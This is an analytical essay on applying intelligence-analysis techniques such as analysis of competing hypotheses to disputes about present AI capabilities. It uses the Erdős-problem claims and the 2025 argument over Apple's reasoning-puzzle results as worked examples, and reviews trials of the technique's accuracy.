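# Applying intelligence-analysis methods to disagreements about what AI can do now

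## What the methods are and what people dispute about AI

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures for weighing rival explanations of incomplete evidence. Intelligence agencies, especially American ones, teach them so that colleagues can see and challenge an analyst's reasoning. People who argue about what artificial intelligence can do today also rely on partial evidence about something nobody can inspect directly, and some of that evidence comes from companies with a stake in the answer. The techniques can help them only if they can turn their dispute into a question that somebody could check, as a group of mathematicians did within days in October 2025.

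### The Erdős claim of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists nearly 1,200 of them and marks each as open or solved. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that one October evening, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which supplied a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

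The first announcement was accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 as "superhuman at literature search" and put "solved" in quotation marks. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had "all been open for decades". Weil later deleted the post. Slashdot reported that Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the website means only that Bloom personally knows of no paper that solves the problem.

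The argument about those ten problems ended once Bloom reduced it to a question that could be checked in the literature, such as whether a solution to problem 339 was in print before GPT-5 produced one. People can argue for years over a broader claim like "AI can do original mathematics". What the answer implied about the model is less obvious. Analysts call evidence diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. A model would find old papers whether or not it could prove new theorems, so the ten references were poor evidence either way. Weil read too much into them, and so did Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, which took the episode as a sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Bubeck later said, in a statement Marcus quotes, that the excitement had been about helping researchers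 navigate existing work, and never about AI discovering results alone.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results at each stage of checking. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders reached a verdict on 200 of them: 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those 63 solved a misreading of the problem rather than the one Erdős meant. The team found existing solutions in the literature for eight of the remaining 13, and the other five appeared to be new. Establishing that a proof was new turned out to be harder than checking it, and the count of new solutions fell from nine as the searchers kept finding older work.

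Amateurs ran into the same trouble. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI solution to problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled it. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price had a solution to problem 728, again from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. But Barreto, who is also a co-author of the DeepMind paper, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The yes-or-no question of whether a solution was new now had four possible answers: it was already in print, it was in print as a special case of another result, it was adapted from a known argument, or it was new.

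Two results in 2026 then removed the doubt about whether AI could do original mathematics at all. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946 and most mathematicians believed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It also reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs.

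### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who moved into analysis in the 1970s, used the cognitive psychology of the time to explain why capable analysts with good information reached bad conclusions. People see what they expect to see, settle on an explanation early, and fit later evidence to it. Extra information tends to raise their confidence more than their accuracy, and knowing about these habits does little to correct them. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999, Heuer therefore proposed that analysts set out their reasoning through an explicit procedure. The handbook Heuer later wrote with Randolph Pherson gives the same rationale in an extract reproduced in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2021), arguing that others can build on and criticise only the thinking they can see.

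Heuer had allies inside the CIA, including Doug MacEachin, who headed its analysis directorate from 1993 to 1996 and promoted "linchpin analysis", a form of structured argument (Sheen 2023, *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). But two intelligence failures did more than any book to spread the methods. The first was the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the post-mortems dealt with relations between the CIA and the FBI, but a RAND study that drew on interviews with analysts across the agencies argued that analysis had been just as central. The second was the agencies' joint judgement in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and a Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that a shared presumption had led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

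The CIA was already revising its training. *Continuous Learning in the DI*, its May 2004 review of analytic fundamentals, opens with the head of analysis calling for more contrarian analysis and comparing the job to doing a 1,000-piece jigsaw with only 200 pieces and no picture to work from. In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made that office responsible for analytic standards and for ensuring that agencies considered alternatives.

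Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, is the result. Its nine tradecraft standards require analysts, among other things, to describe how good their sources are, explain uncertainty, separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Weil's post would have failed at least two of the standards, because it did not explain where the label "unsolved" came from and it presented an inference as a finding.

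The unclassified introduction to the methods is CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which dates from 2009 and covers twelve techniques in three groups. The diagnostic group has most to offer in a dispute about the present:

- A key assumptions check lists what a conclusion takes for granted and asks what would follow if each item were false. For the Erdős claim the fatal item was that "open" meant unsolved. A second weak item was that an old problem must be a hard one. Terence Tao, the mathematician who tracks AI results on these problems, warns that many of the easier ones have never had serious attention, a caution that The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* relays.
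- An information quality check reviews how reliable each source is and how well it supports each claim.
- Indicators are observable events, named in advance, that would favour one hypothesis over another.
- Analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's own invention, rates each piece of evidence against every rival explanation and favours the one with least evidence against it.

Contrarian techniques challenge a prevailing view. In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best case against it; in a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue rival positions from the same evidence. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, analysts work out how an unlikely but grave event could happen; in "what if?" analysis, they assume it has already happened and reason backwards. Imaginative techniques broaden the range of ideas considered at the start. They are brainstorming, outside-in thinking (starting from broad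 outside forces), red team analysis (reasoning as an adversary would) and alternative futures analysis (building several scenarios from the main uncertainties). Most of these techniques are meant for anticipating events or an opponent's thinking, so they are less useful for judging what a model can do now. The agencies adopted all twelve techniques with little experimental evidence that they make judgements more accurate.

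### What a capability claim contains

People infer a model's capabilities from a score or a solved problem observed under particular conditions. A complete claim has roughly the form "model M, prompted in way E, inside scaffold S, with budget B and k attempts, succeeds on a fraction p of the tasks in set T, by scoring rule R." The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Most public claims include only M and p, so two people can quote different values of p without contradicting each other.

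Prompting alone can determine a test's result. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. This is an example of elicitation, the work a tester does to get a model's best performance. A tester who skipped it might have recorded a failure and attributed it to the model's ability rather than the prompt.

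The budget and the number of attempts matter as much, and mathematics offers an unusually clean way to measure their effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 68 Erdős conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty. A model must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With further attempts, some on larger budgets and with other agent settings, the same model resolved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The official count also depended on how the testers calculated costs. OpenAI had not yet published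 the model's prices, so they first used an older model's rates, which were about half the true ones. At those rates, the model had resolved three conjectures within the limit. The testers removed the third when the real prices showed that it had cost $405.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If p were one third, purely as an illustration, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70 per cent, in three attempts and about 98 per cent in ten. So "it usually fails at this" and "it can do this" may both be true of the same model and problem.

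The scaffold and the choice of tasks also change the figure. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI, gave several systems ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold running the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Seven out of ten in this test and two out of 68 in the other is a large gap for nearly the same model within a few weeks, and most of it must come from the difficulty of the problems and the demand for computer-checkable proofs. Even the ranking of models changes between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra first in mathematics and three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software on the scale that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks. Their successors, GPT-6.2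 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, top that index overall, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for employees when Epoch tried them on its own office work.

Claims also go out of date. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A claim based on the September score that "AI can solve about 3 per cent of such problems" would have held only for one budget in one month.

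Announcements like OpenAI's also have gaps. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat four that Tao listed in a 2026 lecture: companies publish successes but not failures, they seldom disclose the cost, outsiders cannot tell how much human experts steered the search, and the solution may draw to an unknown extent on existing literature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) has a matching list of what a sound test needs, including proper elicitation, the same protocol for every model, controls and baselines, and an account of statistical uncertainty. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so outsiders can fairly hold its members to this standard.

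### Which disagreements a test can decide

Filling in the missing conditions will resolve some disputes but not others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first appeared in December 2025) offers a useful way to sort them. It treats an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, which can be of five types: definitions, present facts, causal beliefs, forecasts and evaluations. Disagreement over each type calls for a different remedy. The examples in the table apply these types to AI and mathematics.

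| Type of premise | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does finding a forgotten proof count as "solving" a problem? | Agreement on a wording; no test can choose it |
| Evidence about the present | Had anyone published a proof before the model wrote one? | A search or a measurement |
| Cause | Did the model or its scaffold account for the extra solutions? | An experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed |
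| Forecast | Will AI solve most of the 68 conjectures by the end of 2027? | Time, though indicators can shift the odds sooner |
| Value | Is it a loss if mathematicians give up problems that AI can solve? | Argument or compromise |

A test can settle the second type of disagreement, and the third if someone can vary the suspected cause. It cannot settle a definition, but the parties usually have to agree on one before a test means much, and doing so was half the work in the Erdős affair. Tests cannot settle disagreements about values either. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore" in trying to solve them. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in the evenings, still works on them for pleasure and compares it to playing the piano. Both accept that the models are very good, but they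 disagree about what to do in response.

An argument often shifts from one type of dispute to another. Proof-checkers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day. By the following Monday, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) was reporting that some people wondered whether the proof marked the beginning of advanced superintelligence, which is partly a question of definition and partly a forecast.

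Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme, and then looked for where optimists and pessimists diverged. On existential risk, present facts made up 19 per cent of the root disagreements, about half of what their share of all premises would predict, while causal beliefs and forecasts together made up two-thirds. If opponents seldom differ over present facts, better measurements of present ability may change few minds. However, the speakers were discussing risk, mostly in separate interviews where nobody pressed them on what a given model had done. A dispute that starts from a capability claim, like the one over GPT-5, is likely to involve more disagreement about present facts. Some forecasts also rest on unstated beliefs about present ability,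 which a key assumptions check is designed to identify.

### Proposals to use the techniques on AI

Advocates have already proposed applying intelligence tradecraft to AI capabilities, but they have not tried it out. One essay by an independent researcher likens the present to the periods before Pearl Harbor and 9/11, when the signals existed but nobody put them together. It recommends threat models built around capability, red team analysis of benchmark trends, and structured techniques to challenge the assumption that progress will be gradual. The last of these is a fair use of the method, but the essay applies it in only one direction. It questions the belief that oversight will have time to adapt, but accepts without question that a rising benchmark score tracks the dangerous ability behind it, an assumption that a full key assumptions check would also have listed.

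The closest thing to a trial has been adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the questions that divide them. Koçak and colleagues describe one such project, in which small groups of experts held structured discussions about AI risk for months but converged little. The project was about long-run danger, so it provides little evidence about how well the approach would work on a narrower question about what a model can do now.

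No controlled experiment seems to have compared people who judge AI capability claims using a structured technique with people who judge the same claims without one. The Erdős problems would be good material, because many of the announcements from 2025 and 2026 have since received a verdict on whether the result was new. Researchers could show readers each announcement as first published, ask half the readers to complete a key assumptions check, and compare both groups' answers with the verdicts. They would need readers who had not followed the story.

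## Analysis of competing hypotheses, worked on the 2025 dispute over reasoning puzzles

A literature search settled the first Erdős dispute. The June 2025 argument over Apple's reasoning puzzles was harder to settle, because the two sides mostly accepted the scores but disagreed about what had caused them. Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses for problems of this kind. The analyst looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

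### Apple's experiment and the first reply

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model on four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. Most of the argument was about two of them:

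- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

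The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, which swaps two rows of counters, and Blocks World, which rearranges stacks of blocks. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A simulator checked every move, and an answer with any illegal move counted as a failure.

Every model's accuracy fell to about zero as the puzzles grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing they mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm for Hanoi and Checker Jumping barely helped.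 The team concluded that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the Claude Opus model with most of the writing. Lawsen blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 disks but not 13, so the largest Hanoi puzzles could not fit. In River Crossing, Apple had kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, but a three-seat boat cannot get six or more pairs across. Apple had therefore marked models as failing puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the full list of 32,767 moves, which would have taken some 330,000 tokens. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though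 Lawsen could not afford enough trials for firm statistics.

Apple's team then revised the paper. They dropped Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, answered the critics in an appendix, and kept their conclusion.

### Steps 1 and 2: hypotheses and evidence

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. In step 1, a group of people with different perspectives lists the possible explanations, and keeps any that nobody has disproved, even if nothing yet supports them. The two papers supply three:

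- Reasoning fails: beyond some size, the model cannot work out or follow a method.
- Too long: the full answer exceeds the allowed length.
- Unsolvable: the puzzle has no solution.

The dispute needs a fourth hypothesis, that the model knows the method but occasionally makes mistakes. If it gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently, its chance of completing n moves without error is 0.99^n. That is 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight and practically zero for ten. A low, steady error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse on a chart of success against number of disks.

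Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and expected events that did not happen. Heuer suggests asking what one would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. If the models failed because the answers were too long, the simulator should have found move lists that were correct but incomplete. Instead it found early wrong moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, even though the complete list would have needed only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. One model did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long", but stopping early cannot explain a wrong move.

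Later experiments gave better evidence because they changed one condition at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves per request, which removed the length problem. The model still failed from about eight disks. They then ran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Size alone was a poor guide to difficulty, since the same model got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat but struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

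The team took the Hanoi result as a sign of "cognition limitations". But asking for short answers does not reduce the total number of moves, and one slip anywhere still ruins the attempt. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with slips directly. Their system made a separate request for each move and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

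1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error, and it did not need a reasoning model. This tested whether the system could carry out a long task that its designers had already broken into steps.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for the source of the slips. They gave three models an explicit algorithm and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They suggest that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier text, until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Independent slips did not fit their data well, so they derived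 a formula with two parameters: a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

which stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and then drops steeply. The formula fitted Hanoi and most of the other tasks they tried, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The fit supports the slip hypothesis, though other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

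This idea also weakens one of Apple's answers to the critics. Apple's team reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that removes the randomness in choosing each token, and the model collapsed slightly sooner. That rules out random choice as the cause of the collapse, but errors in attention would remain at temperature zero.

### Steps 3 and 4: the matrix

In step 3 the analyst puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, rating each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Heuer allows any notation for the ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a common scale that runs from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The ratings below are illustrative judgements.

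| Evidence | Reasoning fails | Too long | Unsolvable | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall to zero as puzzles grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight-disk Hanoi goes wrong near move 40 of 255 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Models fail River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves) | 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro takes 100 pairs across in a boat for four | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
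| Models write a correct program for 15 disks | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight disks still defeat Gemini 2.5 Pro a few moves at a time | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Supplying the algorithm does not help | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One move per request, with voting, solves 20 disks | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −4 | −6 | −2 | −2 |

The program counts only mildly against "reasoning fails", because code for the Tower of Hanoi is widely available online and a model could recall it without being able to reason. Apple's team refused to allow tools for much the same reason, comparing the puzzles to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. River Crossing with three pairs counts against "slips" because the first error came as early as move 4, and a model that slipped that often could not have reached move 40 in Hanoi.

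Step 4 is to refine the table by rewording hypotheses and deleting evidence that does not separate them. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. The first row is therefore deleted, although it was the headline finding and the one newspapers repeated. The most diagnostic rows come from experiments that removed a suspected cause. Asking for a program and asking for a few moves at a time both tested the length explanation, and leaving out the impossible puzzles tested the solvability explanation.

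### Steps 5 to 8: the conclusion and how firm it is

Step 5 is to work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. "Too long" does worst, and "unsolvable" ties with "slips" for first place. But "unsolvable" is absurd as a general answer, since every Hanoi puzzle has a solution. It does well because it implies nothing about Hanoi, so it gets zeros there instead of minuses. The tie also shows that the question was badly framed, because the failures Apple reported need not have had a single cause. The remedy is to go back to step 4 and ask about each puzzle separately.

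Step 6 is to check how far the conclusion depends on a few items. The strongest mark against "reasoning fails" comes from River Crossing with 100 pairs, which Dellibarda Varela's team ran ten times on a model Apple had not tested. Without that row, "slips" leads alone with −1, and "reasoning fails" improves to −2. The program test had few trials, but *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar comparison on a different task. Without tools, two frontier models collapsed on deep circuit problems, but they did much better when they could write and run code.

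Step 7 is to report the likelihood of every hypothesis. On this evidence, slips are likely to be the main cause of failure in Hanoi with eight to ten disks. A deeper failure of reasoning is possible, partly because slips do not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The output limit is very unlikely to be the cause with eight to ten disks, though it would have stopped any model at 13 or more. In River Crossing, we can learn nothing about the models from Apple's results for six or more pairs, but with three pairs the models did fail to plan within the rules.

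Apple's team showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures without tools, and that a higher output limit would not have fixed this. Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that a model can know a method it fails to carry out step by step. But neither "fundamental barriers" nor output limits explain all the results. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Someone who counts reliable execution as part of reasoning will call a mistake on move 40 a failure of reasoning, and running the puzzle again will not change that.

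Step 8 is to name future observations that would change the conclusion. If slips are the cause, halving the slip rate should let a model solve puzzles with about one more disk, so better models should fail at larger puzzles without any qualitative change. A test could also separate slips in choosing a move from slips in keeping track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which the model receives the best strategy and must write out each move and the resulting position.

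The 2026 evidence mostly fits the first prediction. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, and both did well on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, usually failed by the third level on the more demanding kinds of puzzle. But the newer models still had limits. At the fourth level of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed, and no model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

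Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But their own formula for the chance of success, roughly p^L, where L is the number of moves, produces a sudden drop in Hanoi even when the error rate is constant. They also record a "collapse" whenever a model fails to give a complete, readable answer within its budget, which again mixes failures of reasoning with failures of output. Both of their leading models are now a generation old. GPT-6 Astra resolved open Erdős conjectures later in 2026, which is strong evidence that trouble with long puzzles did not reflect a general limit on reasoning.

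### What the scoring rule leaves out

"Slips" and "unsolvable" tie because the technique adds up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this general problem with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B scores −1 and A scores −2, so B ranks above A even though four of the five items fit A better.

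Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, uses all five. In its simplest form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. In his chapter, Heuer suggests a similar optional method, in which the analyst estimates for each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

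To apply the theorem, someone has to turn the ratings into probabilities. For illustration, let 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Item | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| All five, multiplied | 0.0656 | 0.0263 | 2.5 |

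If A and B are the only possibilities and start out equally probable, and the items are independent, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of A, which gives it a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71 per cent. The scoring rule had put B first because it did not count items 1 to 4, all of which favour A. If the prior odds had been 4 to 1 against A, the same evidence would give it a probability of about 38 per cent. Mandel and colleagues criticise the technique because it does not require analysts to consider such base rates.

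The same conversion breaks the tie in the puzzle matrix. With equal priors, the evidence favours "slips" over "unsolvable" by about 8 to 1. The first row has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect this result and step 4 can safely delete it.

That figure of 8 to 1 is too high because the rows are not independent. We can multiply likelihood ratios only if, assuming a given hypothesis is true, learning one item does not change the probability of another. Three of the Hanoi rows (the early error, the failure in short requests and the failure with the algorithm supplied) may all reflect one tendency to slip. Counting them as a single item with a ratio of 1.8 cuts the odds to about 4 to 1. In the example with A and B, if items 1, 2 and 4 were three reports of the same observation, A's probability would drop from 71 to 44 per cent, reversing the answer. The proper calculation uses the probability of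 each new item given the hypothesis and all the earlier items, which is harder to judge. Adding up minuses does not avoid the problem, since three reports of one unfavourable fact would count three times.

### The argument over falsification

Heuer stressed evidence against a hypothesis for two reasons. First, favourable evidence can never prove a hypothesis, because it may fit a rival equally well, whereas a single contrary item may be enough to reject it. Second, people look for support for what they already believe, and anyone can list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable idea.

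Mandel and colleagues reject the logical argument as a misuse of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by refuting theories. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Intelligence analysts usually ask about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report seldom rules out either answer. They add that the technique never defines "consistent". It might mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis or the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and the two can differ greatly. Someone with malaria is very likely to have a high temperature, but someone in London with a high temperature is unlikely to have malaria.

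Bayes' theorem partly supports each side. Contrary evidence is decisive when it would be almost impossible if the hypothesis were true. If a rating of −2 stood for a likelihood of 0.02 instead of 0.1, A's probability would fall from 71 to 33 per cent despite the four items in its favour. The puzzle dispute has one clear example. Three pairs can cross in a boat for two in 11 moves, so the "unsolvable" hypothesis cannot explain the failures at that size, whatever else supports it. Most of the other evidence only shifts the odds, so favourable items deserve weight too.

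Heuer calls the count of minuses a rough ranking and tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." His psychological argument still holds despite the criticism, but it is a reason to search for contrary evidence, not to ignore favourable evidence once someone has found it. How much harm the tally does in practice depends on how analysts use it, which researchers have tested in trials.

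## Experiments on whether analysis of competing hypotheses improves judgement

Analysts who learn Heuer's technique mostly ignore its rule of scoring hypotheses only by the evidence against them. In the largest trial with working analysts, 25 people took a half-day course in the technique and then used it on a test problem. Only five followed the rule. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which is closer to what Bayes' theorem requires. The rule's flaw therefore explains little of the trials' main finding, that people who use the technique are seldom more accurate than people who don't.

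### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran that trial at a British intelligence organisation with 50 analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to take the course before doing the problem and to follow all eight steps. The other half did the problem before taking the course. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written working of the same 50 people, so the two papers describe one experiment.

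The problem concerned a captured man from an imaginary region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts learned which of 12 features the man had and how common each feature was in each tribe. For example, 90 per cent of the Conda were under 40, but only 10 per cent of the Acanda were. The analysts estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8 per cent for the Acanda, 15 for the Bango, 46 for the Conda and 31 for the Dengo.

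| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (average gap from the Bayesian probabilities) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100 per cent) | 177 per cent | 154 per cent |
| Correlation between ratings of how useful each feature was and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
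| Checked how far the conclusion depended on its assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The difference in mean error was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.02 in the technique's favour to 0.11 against it, so the technique may have improved accuracy slightly or reduced it by a fairly large amount. Much of the difference arose because some analysts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. After the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100 per cent, the two groups were about equally accurate.

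Both groups did badly. Random answers would have had a mean error of 0.33, but answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have given a mean error of about 0.135. Ignoring the evidence and copying the population shares would have given errors of 3, 5, 16 and 14 percentage points, a mean error of 0.095.

The correct answer to this problem depended on the base rates. Multiplying the likelihoods of all 12 features gives odds of about 1.09 to 1, slightly favouring the Acanda over the Conda. But the Conda are six times as common, so the final odds are 6/1.09, or about 5.5 to 1, in favour of the Conda. An analyst who read every feature perfectly but forgot the population shares would have wrongly chosen the Acanda. The technique has no step for base rates, and the analysts who used it were much less likely to consider them. Even so, about a third of each group correctly chose the Conda.

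The technique did help analysts recognise which evidence mattered. Mandel and colleagues measured a feature's usefulness by how much knowing it improves the chance of naming the right tribe, and the trained group's ratings tracked this measure far better than the untrained group's. But this did not make the trained group's probabilities more accurate. In the untrained group, people who rated the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, whereas in the trained group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the matrix row by row focuses analysts on each piece of evidence, which they then combine with only a crude tally. The researchers had not predicted this result and want it replicated.

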